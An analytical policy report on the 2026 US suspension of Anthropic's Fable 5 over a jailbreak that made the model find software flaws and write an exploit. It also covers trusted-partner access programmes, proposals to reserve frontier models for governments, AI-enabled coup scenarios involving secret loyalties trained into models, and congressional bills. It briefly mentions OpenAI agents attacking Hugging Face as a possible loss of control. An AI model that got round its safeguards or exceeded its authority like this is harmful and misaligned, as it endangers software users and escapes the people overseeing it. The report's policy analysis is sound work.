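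Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that evening. The company described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed online, but switching to them was not always simple. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search their internal tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the suspended models.

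The document was an *is-informed letter*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

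Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives replies but never the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that some lawmakers think the bureau lacks that power now.

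The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities, so access might eventually transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat similar cases this way. For example, sharing a finished program with a foreign national inside the United States does not count as a controlled "release", even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The government's legal position is stronger for employees who handle the model's weights.

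The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported on 17 July. He also said that there had been no review across government departments, because an is-informed letter does not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

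### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next few days these organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the safer Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials were relying more on who the users were than on the model's safeguards.

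The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic had first trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the technique that had worried officials in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

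At the same time, Anthropic promised that before releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it would give government officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to tell them about serious *jailbreaks*, techniques that get round a model's safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so they were not necessarily conditions for lifting the controls.

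### Where the accounts conflict

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Much of what happened next is known only from unnamed sources. Two people told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Officials encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the government, according to an Axios report summarised by The Decoder.

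Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call", which may be true in the sense that officials evaluated the model themselves. But if the sources are right about the dates, officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter, so any new testing must have been brief. CAISI does seem to have tested one of the company's models a few days earlier.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved and how serious the jailbreak was.

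| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Fable 5's launch | An unnamed official says Anthropic released the model knowing that a jailbreak was possible | The company says the government explicitly approved the launch |
| Response to the warning | A person familiar with officials' thinking says Anthropic at first refused to do anything | A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem |
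| Danger of the jailbreak | Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber abilities | The company says weaker models could produce the same results |
| Quality of the safeguards | An unnamed official says CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes | The company says CAISI researchers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong |

Anthropic has better evidence than officials do about how dangerous the jailbreak is. It named the models that found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so others can try to repeat its tests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome and ran the tests itself, but officials have described their own tests only in general terms.

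Anthropic's claim of explicit approval is harder to assess. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. The lack of objection doesn't show that officials approved the launch.

Part of the problem was that neither side had an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

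- how much more it allows a user to do than existing tools do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily people can find out about it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point. A shared scale would make it harder for the government to justify suddenly withdrawing a model over a minor flaw, though it would not give the government legal authority to withdraw one.

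### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

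OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it said publicly that it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), which puts the first group at 20 partners, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a much larger government role in a memo to employees. He told them that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his staff, so the memo is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

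Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI did not want the process to become permanent and argued that such limits keep the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. On 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned, Axios reported that GPT-5.6 was still on hold and that OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government.

### Gold Eagle and the confusion over membership

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies are to find and fix software flaws. Its stated purpose does not require control over AI companies' customers. But CNBC, in the article reposted by ChinaTechNews, cited an unnamed person who said the programme would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. One person also told CNBC that future releases under Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval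 for each partner.

In June, the Commerce Department decided who could use Mythos 5 by requiring a licence for it and then listing the organisations that were exempt. A White House official later told CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That doesn't fully describe what happened in June, but it could still accurately describe the policy from July onwards.

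The evidence for a permanent approval system is much weaker. CNBC cited one unnamed person who said the government would have to approve both companies' lists for future releases, but Constantin's summary of the report describes this approval as an existing requirement.

By September, companies were eager to join the trusted-partner programme but unsure how it worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests membership may be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America".

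Events in the autumn suggest that companies kept or regained a substantial role in choosing early users. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic's announcement does not mention government approval, though officials may still review names privately.

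The administration's talks with the accord's signatories on 3 December did not concern the selection of trusted partners. The milestones that CNA reports cover auditors and internal controls, and include a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

### How voluntary is it?

Executive Order 14409 does not require companies to agree a list of partners with the government, and it sets no penalty for refusing. A company that refuses could nevertheless face several consequences:

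- The Commerce Department could send it an is-informed letter like Anthropic's, which took effect at once. Lutnick warned Anthropic that ignoring the letter could bring criminal and civil penalties.
- It could lose sales and customers while its model is offline and its competitors' models are not.
- Investors could lose confidence. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, had just filed papers to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown could stand in the way.
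- It could lose government business, as Anthropic did after its dispute with the Pentagon.
- Its wider release could take longer. Altman told OpenAI staff that a limited preview was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next company to come forward "voluntarily", Kessler openly acknowledged the threat. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Similarly, in The Decoder's account of 12 June, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and sent the letter after it refused.

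A company could challenge such a letter in court, perhaps successfully. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter to Anthropic was on "very shaky legal ground". But a lawsuit does little to protect a product that may be out of date within months, so the threat can work even if a court would eventually reject the legal argument behind it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

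Companies have some bargaining power. The government wants their models for its own cyber defence, and a shutdown harms the American businesses that use them. OpenAI criticised the process in public without any known punishment. But refusal is risky for a large developer with foreign customers or employees, so cooperation is less voluntary in practice than it is in law.

### Is a list agreed with the government worth having?

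The security case for government involvement is strongest when officials know something that a developer does not. Anthropic can judge how many systems depend on a company's software, but an intelligence agency is better placed to know whether that company has hidden ties to a hostile state. One careless or compromised partner could pass on access to a model or details of unrepaired flaws. The dispute over the Korean company shows why officials would want to see the names first, but it does not prove that they were right about the company, because the accusation came without public evidence. SK Telecom, which some news reports identified as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

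Leaving the choice to developers also has drawbacks, because they have commercial reasons to favour important customers and investors. Amazon, for example, was a Glasswing launch partner and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Government involvement could help a small water company get early access when no AI developer would think to invite it.

These arguments justify a security check more clearly than letting officials choose every customer. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need advanced cyber tools. If the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in a thousand. Officials approving customers one by one could not review the rest before the head start ended, so they would need general rules that applicants could read.

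The lack of published criteria also makes it hard for a rejected company to appeal, because it may not know whether officials doubted its security, suspected its owners or never considered it. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners as a political favour. However, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's troubles might end with "an attitude fix". If personal relations influenced whether a model could stay online, outsiders have reason to worry that such relations could also influence who may use one.

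Large companies gain the most from the present arrangement. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a smaller competitor without access must use weaker tools. A large company is also more likely to have staff in Washington who can find out how to join. Starting with the biggest software makers makes sense because their fixes protect the most people, but the commercial advantage grows the longer everyone else waits.

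Foreign allies have had the least certainty about access. Anthropic's June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, but the government's list of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to other partners at home and abroad. Foreign users could use Fable 5 again from the next day, but its safeguards block much of the work defenders do. American companies depend on software and equipment from allied countries, so delays abroad can leave flaws unfixed in the US too.

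UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The Trump administration later asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but has since reversed that request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), an October news report. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

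Open-weight developers fit badly into a system of trusted partners. They can let a few organisations use a model first, but once they publish the weights, they can't restrict later users by nationality or purpose. After that, an is-informed letter would also be of little use, because export rules exempt freely available software. An American open-weight developer that wanted to cooperate would need to know the government's rules well before its release date, but Stan reports that most such developers got no preview of them.

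Foreign open-weight developers can ignore the system. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance. David Sacks said, "This is how you lose the AI race." UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still much weaker at writing exploits, so American restrictions still had some value. But Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Under those conditions, a short head start for defenders makes sense, but a long one mainly holds back the organisations that obey the rules.

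A fairer system would publish the criteria for joining, set a deadline for decisions and give rejected applicants a reason that they could challenge. Officials could still keep intelligence about particular companies secret. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a common export control for models with certain technical abilities, instead of sending private letters to individual companies. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence, though the department would first have to establish that access to a model counts as an export.

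## Should the most capable models be reserved for governments?

The early-access arrangements of 2026 kept a few models from the public for weeks. Some people want the strongest models reserved for governments for much longer, or permanently. There is a reasonable case for a short head start for cyber defence, but the case for permanent reservation is weaker because other developers soon build comparable models and a government with sole use of very capable AI could use it against its own citizens.

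### Four proposals

The proposals differ in who holds the model weights, who may use the model, and whether private companies may keep training models above a certain size.

The mildest way to reserve a new model is to give officials and chosen defenders a temporary head start, while the developer keeps the weights and releases the model later. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary head start of up to 30 days. A stricter law could make the delay compulsory, or extend it until software companies had repaired the worst flaws the model found.

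The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission, which advises Congress, wants multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wants AI supplies to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not specify who would hold the weights or use the finished system, and it does not call for a ban on private work. The proposal is closer to a large procurement programme than to the original Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the factories and the bombs.

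Nationalisation would bring existing laboratories under public ownership or control. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account, the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. Officials could then decide who used a model without holding its weights. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers seizure unlikely in most democracies but argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, procurement and security vetoes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, which would bring in money but little control. According to SoylentNews, a technology discussion site, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it "might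 be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think that likely.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most exclusive arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only one international facility would be allowed to train advanced general-purpose models. It would isolate its systems from the internet and vet its scientists. It would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded. Member countries would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries, but not necessarily the research. Everywhere else, governments would make cloud providers block training runs above a suggested cap of 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, explains that the cap would let the facility study how to control powerful systems without having to race anyone.

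That cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so all 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the EU threshold by mid-2025 would have exceeded it. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation would reach the cap in about seven hours.

Later proposals try to make an international project more practical. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as closer to work in progress, proposes a project that would start with a small group of democracies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. According to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI and from stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

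| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | Private work above a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary head start | The developer | Government and chosen defenders, then customers | Allowed |
| National project (2024 commission) | Not specified | Not specified | No ban proposed |
| Nationalisation (Sanders) | The companies, with the state as a major shareholder | Whoever the company and the state allow | No general ban |
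| MAGIC | The international facility | The facility, then member states after safety checks | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Forethought's project | Member countries, with divided control | Members, with some benefits for others | Banned at the frontier |

Two other proposals reject exclusive government control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to private companies that governments regulate and people around the world can invest in. The paper claims this would be more practical than creating a new international body if AGI is only a few years away. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for banning everyone, including governments, from building AI vastly more capable than people.

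### Does the argument for reservation hold?

The security argument is that governments should hold the most dangerous models because some AI capabilities could cause mass harm, nobody can take back a model after its release, and states have security and public accountability that companies lack.

The first step is plausible for cyberattacks. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The quotation is second-hand and comes from an essay that argues for a ban. UK AISI's published tests support a much more modest claim about small, weakly defended networks, but criminals would want even that ability.

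A government could reserve only a version with fewer safeguards, like Mythos 5, instead of the whole model. This would keep most of the commercial and scientific benefits, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold. Reserving models would be less effective against biological weapons, because a rule for the largest general-purpose models would miss small specialised tools.

The second step is true of open-weight models but only partly true of models that run on the developer's computers. Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 in one evening, which stopped further use but could not undo what people had already done with the model, such as finding flaws or collecting answers to train another model. The step therefore supports strict rules on publishing and protecting weights more than a ban on paid access.

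On the third step, a government could probably protect weights better than most companies, because states can run classified sites, investigate staff and prosecute spies. But it would also attract more determined spies. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public even though it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies still obtained key information from it. If Rudd's remark is accurate, it also weakens this step, because Mythos could break into the classified systems that would guard a reserved model.

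Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that people cannot leave such a dangerous technology to "oligarchs". Elected governments are accountable to voters in a way that company founders are not. But voters can judge only what they know about, and the White House has not even published its framework for testing models. Reserving the most capable models for governments would add to the secrecy unless a law required regular public reports.

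Sanders gives a different reason for public control. He argues that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and code, so the public should own part of the result. *Reason* replies that using past work does not create a debt. Sanders's argument is about sharing profits and power, and even if he is right, it does not justify keeping the public from using the models.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for central control, always on similar grounds. This history is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it does not rule out AI being more dangerous than earlier technologies.

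### How long would a reservation last?

Reserving a model for governments stops being useful once anyone can download one with the same abilities. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If a government reserved a new model for a year from 1 January, a foreign company might publish the weights of a roughly equal one by about 1 May. For the other eight months, the rule would restrict the people who obeyed it while attackers used the foreign model.

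The lag varies widely between abilities. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably, and was still far behind at writing exploits. A government could therefore justify reserving exploit-writing for longer than the average lag suggests. Reserving a model might also lengthen the lag, since foreign developers without access to it could not train on its answers.

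Four months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, although Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than they could fix them. It is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new biological threat.

A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of rivals could reserve each new model in turn, which would keep it about four months ahead even though no single model stayed exclusive for long. But companies now pay for training partly with money from customers, and a government that kept the best models to itself would have to replace that income.

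A worldwide cap would last longer because it would also bind open-weight developers. The largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 500 times MAGIC's cap. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5 each year, a run at the cap would match Grok 4 after:

log(500) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 6.8 years

At a factor of 6, it would take about three and a half years. These figures assume that governments enforce the cap everywhere and that research on algorithms continues at the same pace.

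Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap as algorithms improved. If algorithms have become 2.5 times more efficient each year since October 2023, the cap would have to fall to about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the end of 2026 to offset the gain. A training run of that size costs about $40,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used. The MAGIC proposal cites an estimate that probably about 30 organisations could assemble enough chips to train a leading model in 2023. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would have to watch a vast number of universities and small companies. The cap would become harder to enforce each year, while the models below it became more dangerous.

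### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can defeat the attempt by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of these people.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer or official could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, plan strategy or hack, so that nobody else could resist them.

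Reserving the most capable models for governments creates the exclusive access described in the third scenario. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer outsiders can test the model. The scenarios are not forecasts, and they assume that AI does much more military and official work than it does now. But officials would find it easier to set limits before they had such systems than afterwards.

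*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the same point about a national project to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. A system strong enough to overpower a foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country. The liberal democracy that the project's supporters want to protect from an authoritarian rival would then depend on the goodwill of those few people.

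Private control has a similar danger, since a company's leaders could also keep the best model for themselves. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it "very unclear" whether a single project would be better or worse than several, but tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power. It notes that much depends on how concentrated power would become even with several projects. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately gives only the case against a single project, concedes that several competing projects may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

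When three or four developers compete, if one of them or the government misuses its model, the others can use comparable systems to detect the misuse and defend against it. Even a good constitution cannot fully replace this advantage.

### What would everyone else lose?

Defenders would lose a tool that attackers might soon have. A government could use a reserved model to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to the companies responsible. It would be much less able to search those companies' private code, and it would have to choose whose systems to examine first. An intelligence agency might also prefer to keep some flaws secret for its own operations.

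Scientists whose work is unrelated to weapons would lose access to the best models. MAGIC would still allow narrow models, such as those for medical images, but not a general-purpose model above the cap that could read papers, write code and plan experiments. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, since many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though this would be somewhat less secure.

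Reserving the most capable models for governments would also reduce outside scrutiny. Amazon's researchers could find the Fable 5 jailbreak, and others could check Anthropic's reply, only because they had access to the models. If only a government could run the model, the public would have to accept the government's account of both the danger and the remedy. Reviewers with security clearances could replace some of this scrutiny, but there would be few of them and the government could choose them.

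All these losses grow the longer access is restricted. A month's delay does most scientists little harm, but under a permanent ban their tools would fall further and further behind the state's.

### Would reservation start an arms race?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate a race to build it, also imply that the race would defeat its own purpose.

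If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by hacking or bombing data centres and chip factories. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China might not understand what was at stake, in which case the United States would have no need to race.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and staff it would need.
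- China might think it could win, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety work.

Spying would create a similar dilemma for the project. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up cheaply. If they can't, they have more reason to attack, and a single heavily guarded site gives them an obvious target. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military force. This is weak evidence because players do not face the consequences of a real war.

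Whether countries can avoid the race depends on what they would gain by winning it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%.

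That result depends heavily on the low score for winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. Above 10, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman defend a low score because even the winner could lose control of its system or lose its democracy. A leader who thinks those dangers are small would give winning alone a higher score.

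Inspections can matter more than trust. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. An agreement with inspections would reverse that decision if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

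This argument is strong against a secret national project that aims for military dominance, but weak against a 30-day head start for repairing software, which would not give anyone dominance. It is also weaker if AI improves gradually, because rivals could keep up and would have less to fear. An allied project that left out China could still provoke the same race. Forethought proposes sharing some of the project's benefits with countries outside it, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or build their own system.

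### Could other controls reduce the danger?

Supporters of reservation can reply that no single official needs to control the model. One suggestion in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* is to divide encrypted pieces of the weights among the founding countries. Cryptographers can design the scheme so that, for example, any four of five countries can assemble the model but three cannot. This protects a stored copy, but someone must assemble the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computers it runs on could keep using it unless the other countries could shut those computers down.

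Legislators could require the executive to report how it used a reserved model, and could withhold money if it refused. Committees that oversee intelligence agencies already do this for secret programmes, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. A legislature could scrutinise the executive's claims better if it also had access to the model. Davidson and colleagues similarly want several independent bodies to share powerful AI capabilities.

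Permanent logs would show who had used the model and for what, including any official who asked it to plan mass arrests or break into an opposition party's computers. Someone outside that official's chain of command would have to see the logs quickly, because an annual review would not stop a coup that took a week. These reviewers would need security clearances, because the logs would also contain secret operations, and they would need protection from dismissal.

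Allied governments could provide an outside check. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* uses Intelsat, the organisation that built the global satellite communications network, as a precedent. Member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly own a strategically important technology. But sharing model weights would be more dangerous than sharing Intelsat's technical information was, because members could copy a model far more easily than a satellite.

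With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority, even if every ally objected. Allies would restrain it only on decisions that required a larger majority or their physical cooperation. Forethought's proposal needs such requirements to stop the leading country from misusing the project.

A leader could try to suspend any of these controls in an emergency. The controls are more reliable when different people control the computers, the logs and the money, and when the arrangement ends automatically unless the legislature renews it.

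### Nuclear secrecy and encryption

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for reserving a technology for governments. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. The Act also made information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even if the government was not involved.

This nuclear monopoly was easier to defend than one on AI would be. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas a thief can steal model weights by copying them. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they have far more civilian uses. The government also controlled the bomb from the start, while private companies developed frontier AI and sold it to hundreds of millions of people.

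Even so, the American monopoly lasted only about four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. The 1946 Act also ended most wartime cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In 1954 Congress let private companies operate nuclear reactors under licence, partly to develop a civilian industry. A country that reserved its best AI for government use would risk excluded allies building their own, and would face commercial pressure much sooner.

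Opponents of reserving the most capable models for governments prefer encryption as a precedent. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export only software with weak keys, often 40 bits long. In 1997 a graduate student using a network of ordinary computers found a 40-bit key in about three and a half hours. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and in January 2000 the government let American companies export most retail encryption after a technical review.

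The restrictions did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, so an attacker could force a supposedly secure connection to use one.

The comparison with encryption fails in two ways. Encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. A competent programmer can also write encryption software at home from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling a frontier model than they had with encryption, but only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

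## What would the bills before Congress require?

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models, and the main proposals differ on who, if anyone, could stop a dangerous release. A 2025 Senate bill would require the Energy Department to test models but not give it a veto. A House draft of June 2026 would rely on audits and fines. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Anthropic's own draft would leave that decision to a federal judge.

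### The four texts

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a compulsory testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. The 269-page draft also covers jobs, education and research. In July they introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

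Anthropic's draft is private, so its details come from news reports and lawyers' summaries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of the story, which Politico first reported on 16 October.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in yearly revenue; most duties start at $500 million | 10^26 FLOP; further duties at two levels of revenue and spending | Very large models from the biggest developers |
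| Incident reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Required; deadline not reported |
| Outside testing or review | Energy Department | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Registered private evaluators |
| Who can stop a model for being dangerous | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
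| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Not reported |
| State laws | No preemption | Preempts laws on model development for three years | Preempts laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Preempts some laws on the same three subjects |

### Which developers would be covered?

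An example shows how much the triggers differ. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and earns $10 million a year.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue test, so it would cover this laboratory in full. The Great American AI Act draft would not cover the laboratory, because its revenue is below $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would require the laboratory to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but not to undergo audits. The audits apply only to "large" developers, which must have both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and this laboratory has earned only $30 million.

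Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, the basis for its draft bill, would cover the laboratory. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer of very large models qualifies if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. Accepting either criterion is a better test of danger than the FRONTIER Act's requirement of both revenue and spending, because a laboratory's revenue has little to do with what its model can do.

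The bills also differ on who could change the compute threshold. Under one, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

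### What would developers have to report?

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than California's S.B. 53 does. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

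Large developers would also have much the same duties as in Illinois, including a public safety framework and a yearly audit, but they would register with the Commerce Department and send it their quarterly risk summaries. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little. Fines would also be heavier because each day would count as a separate violation. A company that broke one rule for 30 days could owe $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

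The Great American AI Act draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law. An employer that retaliates would owe double back pay with interest, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The FRONTIER Act does not include this protection.

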